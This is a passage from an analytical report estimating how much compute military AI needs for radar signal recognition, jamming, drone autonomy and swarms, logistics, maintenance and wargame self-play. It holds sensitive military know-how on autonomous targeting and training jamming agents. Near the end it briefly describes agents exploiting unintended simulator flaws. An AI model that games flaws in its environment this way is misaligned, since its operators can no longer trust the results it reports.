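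General chatbots do badly at recognising signals directly. Four of the cheaper commercial ones scored 7% to 17% on a set of perception tasks, against 59% for LEMMO. Chatbots do better when they can write analysis software. *EMRB* (2026) tested 14 language models this way on artificial signals, and their overall scores ranged from 24% to 79%. The average score fell from 85% on basic measurements to 21% on designing a complete system. A frontier model might therefore help engineers study a new radar overnight, even though it is too slow to control a jammer.

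The tests of countermeasures are weaker evidence. Han and colleagues scored PReD's anti-jamming advice by how closely its wording matched reference answers, which does not show that the advice would work against a real jammer.

### Simulation in the data centre

Simulation has no millisecond deadline, and it can occupy many chips. An air force may want to know how an aircraft reflects radar from every direction, so that it can recognise the echo or imitate it. The exact method divides the aircraft's skin into patches about a tenth of a wavelength wide and solves for the electric currents on all of them together. For a fighter with 200 square metres of skin and a 10-gigahertz radar, that means roughly 50 million unknowns. Covering directions half a degree apart, two polarisations and 100 frequencies takes 33 million solutions. If each needs 200 rounds of calculation at 30,000 FLOP per unknown,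 the total is:

(5 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^4) × 200 × (3.3 × 10^7) ≈ 10^22 FLOP

This work usually needs 64-bit numbers. At 10% of the H100's 64-bit peak, the calculation would take 415,000 H100-hours, or 47 chips running for a year. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested for electromagnetic and infrared modelling would take about three years to finish it. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the number of rounds depends heavily on the aircraft's shape.

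Ray tracing, which needs less compute, follows imaginary rays as they bounce off the aircraft. At 5.5 million rays per view and 3,000 FLOP per ray, the same 33 million cases take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or a day on one H100. Ray tracing is less accurate around edges and inside engine intakes, so a laboratory might use the exact method for a few important angles only.

Generating signals takes little compute by comparison. A billion artificial recordings of a million samples each, at 1,000 FLOP per sample, would take 10^18 FLOP, or about 40 H100-hours at 10% of the chip's 32-bit peak. Storing them would take 4 petabytes, but TorchSig can generate signals during training so that they don't need to be stored.

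The simulator can also train a jamming agent by reinforcement learning. The agent chooses a frequency, a power level or a false echo, the simulated radar responds, and the software rewards the agent if the radar loses its target. If one training run has 10 billion such exchanges, each simulating 100,000 samples at 1,000 FLOP per sample, the simulation takes 10^18 FLOP. A thousand runs, to cover many radars and settings, would take about 41,000 H100-hours at the same efficiency, or a hundred days on 17 H100s. The agent's own network would add little if it had around a million parameters.

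Computing the exact reflections of ten fighter-sized aircraft and ships would bring the total simulation budget to about 4.2 million H100-hours, or 480 H100s running for a year. Large ships would need much more compute, so ray tracing would probably replace the exact method for them. A shortage of H100s would slow this work, but ordinary supercomputer processors can also do 64-bit calculations, and China builds its own supercomputers.

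### Recordings, receivers and computing power

The shortage of recorded enemy signals is probably the tightest limit. Armed forces keep some radar modes switched off in peacetime so that nobody can record them, and a simulator can reproduce only what its designers know or guess. Shen and colleagues attribute the lack of public data partly to confidentiality. Of the 35.9 million signals they assembled, only 588,000 were real. *EMind* (2025), which presents another Chinese foundation model, also names the scarcity of large, high-quality datasets as an obstacle. Researchers can easily record their own transmitters, as with the 1.1 million over-the-air recordings in *IQFM A Wireless Foundational Model for I/Q Streams in AI-Native 6G* (2025), but an enemy's radar is harder to record.

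Zhou and colleagues' results on a test with 23 classes of radar waveform allow a direct comparison between labels and model size. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Labelled examples at each noise level | 17 million parameters | 115 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Full training set | 87.1 | 87.5 |

Using ten times as many labels raised scores by about 20 percentage points, while using almost seven times as many parameters raised them by three at most. However, a few well-chosen recordings can help a lot. *RFPrompt* (2026) reached 74% on one modulation test with 400 training examples, while changing only 0.34% of a pretrained model's parameters.

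Artificial signals do not fully close the gap. Zou and colleagues trained RF-GPT entirely on them and cite a follow-up test with live transmissions. The model scored 96 on signals like those in its training data, but 40 on weak, unfamiliar ones. In most of these benchmarks, a model also chooses among types it has already seen. This is much easier than the problem a cognitive system faces, so high scores are weak evidence of how a jammer would handle a new radar.

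Performance also depends on the receiver and transmitter. A model cannot recover a signal that the antenna barely picks up, and a well-chosen countermeasure fails if the amplifier is too weak. MERLIN, which Shen and colleagues designed for noisy conditions, averaged 79% overall but 65% when the noise was stronger than the signal. Adding more noisy examples to the training data had helped only slightly. Better antennas and faster converters between analog and digital signals would address the problem more directly. Older US export controls restrict the fastest converters, so withholding components may limit a jammer more than withholding AI chips.

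Computing power matters most for bulk signals intelligence, where analysts can wait for results. Running the 17-million-parameter Radio-FM model on every sample from a thousand receivers like the one above would take about 1,900 H100s at 40% utilisation. Using a Fourier transform to first discard the 99% of windows without a signal of interest would reduce that to 19. A service that wanted to find very faint signals could not discard as many windows, so it would need more chips.

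Secrecy makes all these figures less certain for military systems than for image detectors. Probasco and colleagues studied only unclassified PLA requests and found none for major weapons systems, the category that would include a fighter's jammer. A secret programme may have far more recordings than any university. But even if the PLA had a thousand times as many as Radio-FM, ten passes with the largest model would take only about 13,000 H100-hours, or five or six H100s running for a hundred days.

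## Autonomy for drones and swarms

Jamming is the main reason why armed forces put AI on drones. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video from its camera, and if the radio link fails near the target, the drone usually misses. Software on board can take over part of the pilot's job. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that what exists now is "task-level autonomy". Four functions matter here, and they need different amounts of compute:

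- Terminal guidance steers the drone onto a target that a person has chosen.
- Navigation without satellite signals keeps the drone on course when an enemy jams GPS.
- Full mission autonomy also finds and selects the target.
- Coordination divides the work among several drones.

### On-board hardware

For terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the video, and the software finds the same patch in each new frame. DroneXL (2026) reports that the operator of a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law can mark a target from a kilometre away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Comparing a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with its surroundings takes perhaps 10 million operations, so tracking at 60 frames a second would take an estimated 0.6 billion operations per second.

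A target-tracking module for a drone costs roughly $70, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, or $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine. Russia fits a similar system as standard to the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that initially cost about $300. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Russian system follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising what the object is.

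The Fourth Law's software also recognises objects, so it can keep tracking a target through shadow or under trees. The smallest YOLO11 detector needs about 1.6 billion FLOP to process a 320-by-320-pixel image, or about 50 billion FLOP a second at 30 frames per second. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company's automatic bombing module contains a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobby computer. The Pi 5 peaks at about 600 billion 8-bit operations a second.

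These cheap parts have made strikes much more likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation, including on the last approach to the target, raises the success rate from 10 to 20% to 70 to 80%. The study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers and counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so the true improvement may be smaller.

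To navigate without satellites, a drone can compare its camera image with stored pictures of the terrain. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Matching a 512-pixel-wide image against a map section twice as wide takes about 300 million operations. Trying 36 headings and five heights once a second would take an estimated 54 billion operations per second, which a Raspberry Pi could manage. A map strip 100 kilometres long and 10 wide, at one metre per pixel, fits in a gigabyte. Snow, darkness or featureless ground can make the matching fail, however fast the processor is.

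Drones with full mission autonomy have probably already killed people. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and flew in a group of about six without sending radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, with terrain images and code listing the types of target to attack. Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and the software chose the exact aim point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit an apartment building on the way.

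Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, although reporters photographed the modules in two other drones. Another Russian drone, the V2U, provides some support. Those Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had no external communications. The V2U reportedly runs a YOLOv5 detector on a Jetson Orin. The small version of YOLOv5 would need about 0.5 trillion FLOP/s at 30 frames a second, a few percent of what even the cheaper Orin modules can do.

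Coordinating drones adds little computation. Assigning a thousand drones to a thousand targets with a standard method takes on the order of a billion operations. The US company Shield AI sells software that lets one person command a team of its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft. Shield AI's *V-BAT Teams* gives the speed of the computer running the software as 100 trillion operations per second, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) identified that computer as a Jetson Orin NX.

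The table gives dense 8-bit speeds, which are half of Nvidia's sparse figures. Jetson prices are approximate launch prices for bulk orders. The speed and power of the cheapest module are estimates based on similarly priced chips.

| Hardware | Example of use | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap guidance module | Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones | 0.5–6 | 1–10 | $50–100 |
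| Raspberry Pi 5 | Automatic bombing; enough for map matching | 0.6 | up to 12 | $60–80 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | Enough for the V2U's detector | 20 | 7–15 | $300 |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | V-BAT teams | 50 | 10–25 | $600 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | Larger drones and vehicles | 138 | 15–60 | $1,600 |
| H200 | Data centres | 1,979 | 700 | about $30,000 |

The Orin NX has a TPP of 50 × 8 = 400. This is a twelfth of the main export threshold of 4,800, a quarter of the 1,600 floor and about a fortieth of an H200. Simmons-Elder and colleagues calculated that the threshold was 48 times higher than the chip's performance, because they compared 100 trillion operations with 4,800 without multiplying by the bit length. Their conclusion that the controls will not limit such weapons still holds. Gupta and Reddie describe the Jetson Orins in Ukrainian drones as roughly 14 times less powerful than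 an H200, a ratio that matches the AGX Orin, the largest of the three.

Even a complete ban has not kept these computers out of Russian drones. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets. Of 465 processors that Ukraine recovered from Russian drones, nearly 57% came from American companies.

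### Training a drone to fly and fight

Developers train flight software mostly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where crashes don't damage hardware. The best-documented example is Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described in *Nature* in 2023. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift's controller is a tiny neural network with two layers of 128 units. It learned from 100 million simulated steps, or about 280 hours of flight at 100 steps a second.

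The training took 50 minutes on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090 gaming card. Even if the card had run at its 32-bit peak throughout, the total would be:

(3.56 × 10^13) × 3,000 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

An H100 at 40% utilisation does that much computation in under five minutes. The team also needed a few real flights to correct the simulator. Swift raced on a known track in steady indoor light.

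Later systems have needed fewer sensors or cheaper computers. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a drone that had one forward-facing camera and an Orin NX. The same year, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a controller that flies drones through forests at up to 20 metres a second on a $21 computer. The controller also lets several drones avoid each other without radio contact. Training it took about two hours on one RTX 4090, or at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP at the card's peak 32-bit rate.

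Air combat takes more simulated experience. In AlphaDogfight, a contest that DARPA held in August 2020, software from the small company Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. Heron credited the software with 4 billion simulations and at least 12 years of experience. The two figures agree if each "simulation" is a single step, with about ten steps a second. For a network with a million parameters that learns from every step four times, the training compute would be an estimated:

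6 × 10^6 × (4 × 10^9) × 4 ≈ 10^17 FLOP

Running the simulator probably took longer than training the network. If one processor core can simulate flight at 50 times real speed, simulating 12 years of flight would take about 88 core-days, or a day and a half on a 64-core server. Developers often train such software against many earlier versions of itself, but training a hundred opponents of this size would take only about 10^19 FLOP, or seven H100-hours. The contest was easier than real combat because the software always had its opponent's exact position.

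Janes reports that Shield AI later bought Heron. DARPA moved on to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software first flew in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard. By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A has no public training budget, but the pace of the programme suggests that flight safety and software checks took more time than training.

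Training a swarm takes more compute because every drone acts at every step. Suppose a developer simulates 100 drones for a billion steps, making 10^11 decisions. With the same million-parameter network, learning from each decision four times takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Rendering a small camera image for each decision, at a billion FLOP per image, takes 10^20 FLOP. At 10% of an H100's 32-bit peak, the run would take about 4,100 H100-hours. A hundred such runs, to try different designs, would take about 170 H100s a hundred days. This is the largest flight-training budget here, but it uses less than a quarter of the 760-chip ceiling for unlicensed foreign data centres.

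The number of interactions can grow faster than the number of drones. If every drone responds to every other, 100 drones have 9,900 interactions and 1,000 drones have 999,000. Designers avoid this by letting each drone respond only to its nearest neighbours, as birds in a flock do. The V2U may work this way. It flies in groups of six or seven and has painted wing markings that other drones' cameras could recognise, though CSIS calls this an inference from images.

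The Institute for the Study of War (2025), by contrast, states that AI drones require "significant computing power, a large data cloud, and long-term testing", but gives no figures for the computing power. The racing and air-combat results suggest that the flight software needs very little computing power, while the X-62A supports the point about testing. Detectors also need regular retraining, but the Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system that lets units retrain them in the field.

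### A vision-language-action model on a drone

The Kyiv Independent describes on-board hardware as a major barrier to full autonomy. Small detectors fit easily on this hardware, so it mainly limits software that must interpret a situation, for example to follow the instruction "search the farm and attack the vehicle with the antenna, but not if civilians are near". A vision-language-action model attempts this by turning images and a written instruction into movement commands.

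OpenVLA, a free model that American researchers released in 2024 for robot arms, has 7 billion parameters. For each action it reads about 300 tokens, mostly from the image, and writes seven. On an Orin NX, assume that the chip achieves 10% of its peak speed, or 5 trillion operations a second, and half its memory speed, or 51 gigabytes a second. If engineers compress each parameter to 4 bits, one action takes an estimated:

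2 × (7 × 10^9) × 300 ÷ (5 × 10^12) + 7 × 3.5 GB ÷ 51 GB/s ≈ 1.3 seconds

The first term is the time to read the image and instruction. The second is the time to write the action, during which the chip fetches the 3.5-gigabyte model from memory seven times.

| Parameters | Decisions per second on an Orin NX | Distance flown between decisions at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11 | 2 m |
| 2 billion | 2.6 | 8 m |
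| 7 billion | 0.8 | 26 m |

A 25-watt computer can therefore run a model of up to about 2 billion parameters that steers the drone in open air. A 7-billion-parameter model could choose where to go about once a second if a small controller like Swift's flew the drone.

Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor could run the larger model about four times a second. It uses up to 130 watts and costs around $3,000. That is too much for a cheap attack drone but acceptable for a V-BAT, which costs about $1 million. At an estimated 4,100 TPP, Thor is much closer to the 4,800 threshold than the Orin modules. A future military drone that depended on large on-board models might need chips above that threshold.

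Training OpenVLA took about 21,500 hours on A100s, which is 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP at 35% utilisation, or 6,000 H100-hours. This excludes the free language model it started from. For a drone version, suppose a developer records 10,000 hours of flight at five decisions a second. That gives 180 million examples, or 54 billion tokens, and ten passes would take:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5.4 × 10^10) × 10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

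Seven H100s could finish this in a hundred days. The developer could then distil the model by training a smaller one to copy its answers. Running the large model once over every example and training a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters for ten passes would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1,700 H100-hours.

The 10,000 hours of flight video would be harder to get than the chips. An attack drone's flight may last ten minutes, so the developer would need 60,000 recordings, each with a description of what the pilot was trying to do. Ukraine and Russia probably have enough video. The PLA, which is not fighting a war, would have to rely more on exercises and simulation.

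### A language model directing a swarm

A ground server can run a much larger model than a drone. Suppose each drone sends the server a 100-token report every ten seconds and receives a 30-token order. The server's model has 30 billion active parameters, so it needs 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The compute then depends on how many reports the model has to read before it writes each order. The estimates below give the number of H100s needed, assuming 40% utilisation for reading and 10% for writing.

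| Drones | One model reads each report once | A separate agent for each drone reads ten reports | A separate agent for each drone reads all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 17 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 170 | 150,000 |

Compute grows in proportion to the number of drones in the first two designs, but with the square of that number in the last, where a swarm ten times larger needs a hundred times as many chips. A sensible developer would avoid most of that increase by processing the shared reports once and letting all the agents reuse the result.

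The design that needs the least compute, in which one agent commands the whole swarm, is slow. Orders for a thousand drones come to 30,000 tokens, which would take five minutes for a model that writes 100 tokens a second. Orders for ten drones come to only 300 tokens and would take three seconds, so commanders would probably divide a large swarm into small groups, each with its own agent. A frontier-sized model with 450 billion active parameters would need 15 times as much compute as the smaller model, or about 250 H100s for a thousand drones whose agents each read ten reports. If every drone also sent a 1,300-token picture every ten seconds, the smaller model would need another 20 H100s.

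A larger difficulty is that the server needs radio links, which an enemy can jam. Text reports from a thousand drones take only about 0.3 megabits a second, but a 50-kilobyte picture from each drone every ten seconds would add 40 megabits a second, and live video from all of them would take 5 gigabits a second. The language model could set goals before take-off or whenever a link is available, but the drones would have to operate on their own when the link fails.

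Real swarms are still much smaller than this. Shield AI (2023) announced that V-BAT teams would begin as small formations and could grow to hundreds or thousands of aircraft. CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine. Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but there is no public evidence that it has fielded one. The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that many so-called swarms use only basic coordination or visual identification.

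### Other limits on fielding

The computer's effect on flight time depends on the size of the drone. A quadcopter with a heavy warhead might draw a kilowatt in flight, so a 25-watt computer would cut its flight time by about 2%. On a small scout that hovers on 60 watts, the same computer would cut flight time by nearly 30%.

Camera quality often matters more than processing power. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian training video comes from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on this footage can tell a tank from a person, but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A larger model cannot recover a uniform badge that the camera did not resolve. In one test, light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for 20 minutes.

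Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, considers control harder than vision for interceptors that chase other drones, because these fast aircraft must fly through thin air, strong wind and the target's turbulence. Simulators reproduce these conditions imperfectly, so engineers have to test outdoors.

Price and production determine how many drones get onboard AI. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total. Fitting all of them with a $70 module would have cost about $140 million, compared with $1.2 billion for Orin NX modules. Bondar told GZERO Media that there is no point in putting something expensive on a drone that an army uses once. Two million of the cheaper Orin Nanos would have a combined TPP equal to about 20,000 H100s, more than two-thirds of the hardware for a hundred-day frontier training run. But each drone needs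 only one small chip, and manufacturers also need two million sets of motors, batteries and cameras. China makes many of these parts and has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine.

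## Logistics, maintenance and wargaming

Logistics software, predictive maintenance and wargaming need very different amounts of compute, although discussions of military AI often group them together because staffs use all three away from the battlefield. A few ordinary servers are enough to plan the movement of an army's supplies or to predict which of its vehicles will break down. Training an ambitious wargame agent can take hundreds of data-centre chips and thousands of server processors.

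### Planning routes and loads

Logistics planning is mostly mathematical optimisation. Planners list the cargo, vehicles, ports and deadlines, and software searches for the cheapest or fastest schedule that stays within limits such as vehicle capacity and crew rest. Most of this software does not learn from data, so it needs no training compute.

The best-known early military planning tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), ran on a desktop workstation. DARPA's contractors built it in the autumn of 1990, and US Transportation Command used it that winter, during the Gulf crisis. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, recommended a Sun workstation with 64 megabytes of memory and a speed of 26.5 million instructions per second. One core of a current laptop is several hundred times faster. A medium-sized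 deployment plan listed about 7,000 loads to move, and a large one about 40,000. Tools like DART cut the time needed to simulate and revise a plan from days to minutes.

The DART program did less than histories of AI often suggest when they credit it with repaying 30 years of DARPA's spending on the field. Skidmore explains in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2* that planners used DART to edit a plan and run it through standard simulations, which showed what would arrive late. People still wrote the plan and decided how to fix it. Berliner and colleagues thought that once the simulations were fast, the main limit was the planners' skill with the new tools.

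Searching for the best plan takes far more compute than testing one, and the amount depends on the size of the problem. For one vehicle that must visit *n* places, the classic exact method takes about:

n² × 2^n operations

Finding the shortest route through 30 stops with the Held-Karp algorithm takes about 10^12 operations. Fifty stops take about 3 × 10^18, and 74 take about 10^26, as many as a frontier training run. Each extra stop roughly doubles the work, so a planner with twice as many chips can add only about one stop in the same time.

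Routing a fleet of vehicles with limited capacity is harder still. With the simplest exact method, each additional customer roughly triples the work. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (Mai, 30 November 2026) proves that doubling is enough, however large the capacity and cost values are. For 50 customers, that reduces the work by a factor of about 600 million, ignoring smaller terms. These are worst cases, and exact solvers designed for practical use often finish much sooner, but none can guarantee the best answer for thousands of stops in a reasonable time.

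Planners with large problems therefore use heuristics, which find a very good plan without proving that it is the best. Accorsi and Vigo (2024), in *Routing One Million Customers in a Handful of Minutes*, routed a million customers in 532 seconds on one thread of a mini computer. Their program builds a rough set of routes and then makes 100,000 attempts to improve it. Each time, it removes a few neighbouring customers, puts them back where they add the least cost, and tries some swaps nearby. Since each attempt affects only a small area, it takes about as long on a large map as on a small one. At two instructions per clock cycle, the whole run took an estimated:

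(3.3 × 10^9) × 2 × 532 ≈ 3.5 × 10^12 instructions

A frontier training run takes about 30 trillion times as many operations. The routes cost 0.40% more than the best known solution, which the same researchers had also found, and the true optimum may be lower.

Extra hardware speeds up this search only to a point. *Asynchronous Cooperative Optimization of a Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem Solution* (Accorsi, Laganà and colleagues, 2025) ran ten solvers on the same plan at once, but the main search became only about six times faster, partly because the solvers increasingly proposed conflicting changes. Graphics chips have not clearly improved on ordinary processors either. *cuGenOpt* (2026) tested a new solver on Nvidia's T4, a 2018 chip with a TPP of about 1,040, against OR-Tools, Google's free routing software. The two solvers did equally well up to 100 stops, but OR-Tools was better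 above 200.

These tests leave out complications of military planning such as aerial refuelling, closed airfields and enemy attack. The US Air Force's airlift planner, ARTIV, handles many of them in five to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024). ARTIV uses optimisation for the basic plan and game theory to model how an enemy might disrupt it. Its developers left out language models, which take much more computing power to run. They were trying to add trucks, trains and ships without exceeding ten minutes, a problem that co-founder Paul Selva called "much more computationally intensive".

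Preparing for many possible disruptions multiplies the computing required. If one plan takes ten minutes on 16 processor cores, replanning for 10,000 combinations of lost airfields, ships and aircraft would take an estimated 27,000 core-hours. About 42 servers with 64 cores each could finish in ten hours without AI chips.

Poor records are a bigger obstacle, since planning software may send trucks to an empty fuel depot if the records show that it has fuel. Berliner and colleagues warned in 1992 that easier access to planning data might create a need for more accurate data. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies US forces, still struggles with its data. DLA's *Transforming Defense Logistics Planning* calls data the most important factor in improving its planning, and lists separate systems with inconsistent standards as a significant challenge. During the 2026 war with Iran, the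 head of Transportation Command, General Randall Reed, said that "smart" systems had helped the command to see what was happening and to develop options faster (DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026)). Some planning is still slow and manual. In 2025, a team in Guam needed nearly 24 hours to arrange for ten tankers to refuel six transport aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission planning*.

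### Predicting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it in time without throwing away good parts. It learns from sensor readings and repair records. One common method trains a large set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about temperature, vibration or hours of use. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

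The US Army tried this kind of software on the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army hired IBM to produce tailored maintenance schedules from the 17 sensors on each vehicle. A whole fleet would produce about 1.2 trillion readings over 72 billion seconds of operation, generously assuming 4,000 vehicles, 500 running hours per vehicle a year, ten years of records and one reading per sensor per second.

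Developers usually summarise such data before training. If each vehicle runs on 250 days a year, the fleet produces 10 million daily summaries in ten years. With 200 measurements in each summary and 1,000 trees of eight levels, training takes about:

10^7 × 200 × 1,000 × 8 ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 steps

At six operations per step, this is about 10^14 operations. A 64-core server would take less than half an hour if each core completed a billion useful operations a second. Training separate models for 300 parts would take the same server about five days.

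A neural network could learn from every reading instead of the summaries. For a network with a million parameters and ten passes through the data, the training compute is an estimated:

6 × 10^6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × 10 ≈ 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP

That is three H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or about one 23-millionth of a frontier training run. Running the network on all 4,000 vehicles at once would take 8 billion FLOP/s, which a Raspberry Pi can deliver.

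Maintenance data contain many readings but few failures. If a gearbox fails on average once in 20 years of service, ten years of records from 4,000 vehicles will include about 2,000 failures. Some of those entries will have the wrong date or part. When mechanics replace a gearbox early, nobody learns when it would have failed.

The US military has been slow to adopt predictive maintenance, even though it requires little compute. The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but an inspector general found that the services had not fully implemented it on any weapon system, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the services also lacked firm plans to measure the results. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on weapons maintenance, according to GAO's *Military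 Readiness*, but without those measurements it is hard to tell how much the software has saved.

Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more* (2022) gives some of GAO's explanations. Mechanics were overworked and sometimes reluctant to learn a new system, and the services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007. Spare parts were not always available. GAO also mentioned limited infrastructure for processing data, which could include a shortage of computers, but the estimates above suggest that collecting data from thousands of vehicles is harder than finding a server to analyse it.

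### Training wargame agents by self-play

Wargaming can take much more compute than logistics or maintenance, because a developer can generate as much training data from simulated games as the hardware allows. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Ordinary processors simulate the game, while AI chips run and train the neural network that chooses the moves.

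Two video-game agents from 2019 provide upper reference points. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II, a game of armies and bases. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. The chip figures below are the developers' published compute budgets, converted to H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The AlphaStar figure is calculated by assuming that its original chips ran at 30% of their peak, and the processor figure for OpenAI Five by assuming an average of 100,000 cores.

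| Agent | Published budget | FLOP | H100-hours | Processor core-hours for simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 12 agents, each using 128 Google TPU v3 chips for 44 days | 2.2 × 10^23 | 150,000 | 53 million |
| OpenAI Five | 770 quadrillion FLOP/s for a day, spread over ten months | 6.7 × 10^22 | 47,000 | 700 million |

Training AlphaStar took about 1/460 as much compute as a frontier training run, an amount 63 H100s could deliver in a hundred days. OpenAI Five would need only 20 H100s for a hundred days, but also about 4,600 servers with 64 cores each to simulate the games. Its agents played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI later trained a stronger version from scratch with about a fifth of the compute, because it no longer had to change the design during training.

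Chinese companies have run similar projects. In 2020 Tencent described training an agent for the game Honor of Kings on 320 GPUs and 35,000 processor cores.

Published military work has mostly used simpler games. The US Naval Postgraduate School trains agents in Atlatl, a game in which units move across a hexagonal grid. The US Army Research Laboratory adapted StarCraft II to represent TigerClaw, an Army battle scenario. In 2017, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation beat human players 7–1 at a national wargaming contest. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that the PLA's Joint Operations College had built an "AI commander" for large simulated campaigns and confined it to the laboratory.

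The cost of moving from such games to a realistic war depends mainly on the simulator. Suppose an agent with 50 million parameters makes 10 billion decisions and learns from each one four times:

6 × (5 × 10^7) × 10^10 × 4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The learning takes about 34 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, whichever simulator the developer uses. The processor time in the table is estimated from guesses about how long one core needs to simulate the consequences of a decision.

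| Simulator | Core time per decision | Core-hours | 64-core servers for a hundred days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon board game | 0.1 milliseconds | 280 | 0.002 |
| Real-time strategy game | 10 milliseconds | 28,000 | 0.2 |
| Campaign with individual sensors and missiles | 1 second | 2.8 million | 18 |
| Campaign with detailed radar and flight physics | 100 seconds | 280 million | 1,800 |

A developer can reduce the simulation time by training a second neural network to imitate the simulator, which moves some of the work to AI chips. If the second network uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per decision, 10 billion decisions take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1,400 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The developer still needs the original simulator to produce training examples and to check that the network's output still matches it.

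Of these three uses, only wargaming is likely to be constrained by a shortage of AI chips, and only in a very large project. Ten complete AlphaStar-sized training runs, to allow for failed designs and different scenarios, would take about 1.5 million H100-hours, or 630 H100s running for a hundred days. That is just under the 760-chip ceiling for unlicensed foreign data centres. A PLA laboratory with 63 chips could do the same work in less than three years. The AI-chip controls mostly don't cover the ordinary server processors that run the simulation, so they do little to restrict it.

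A poor simulator would limit most military projects before a lack of chips did. AlphaStar trained in the same game it was tested on, and it began by imitating 971,000 human matches. Militaries have records of far fewer wars, and their simulators must rely on estimates of enemy weapons. Suppose a simulator gives a missile an 80% chance of hitting a ship, but the true figure is 50%. An agent trained to achieve a 95% chance of at least one hit will learn to fire two missiles, which would really give it a 75% chance. It would need to fire five to reach 95%.

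If a number in the simulator is wrong, more self-play would train the agent to rely on it more. It can also lead an agent to exploit errors that no person has noticed. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to ride on top of boxes, which the designers had not intended. A wargame agent might similarly find a route through a gap in the simulated radar coverage that doesn't exist in the real coverage. Exercises and weapons tests can expose some of these errors, but the PLA has had no major war since 1979 in which to check the rest.

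## Language models for intelligence work, planning and cyber operations

Most specialised military systems, such as target detectors, jammers and logistics planners, need a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model. But intelligence analysts, staff officers and cyber units increasingly use the same general-purpose language models as everyone else. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, explains that these models are cheap to adapt from civilian to military use, because a model used for customer support can also analyse intelligence.

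A military can train its own model, fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), or run an existing model as it is. Training a frontier model takes about 70 million H100-hours, while a simple fine-tuning job can take fewer than 50 H100-hours. In all three cases, the military needs enough chips to run the model for its daily work.

### Training a model: Unit 8200

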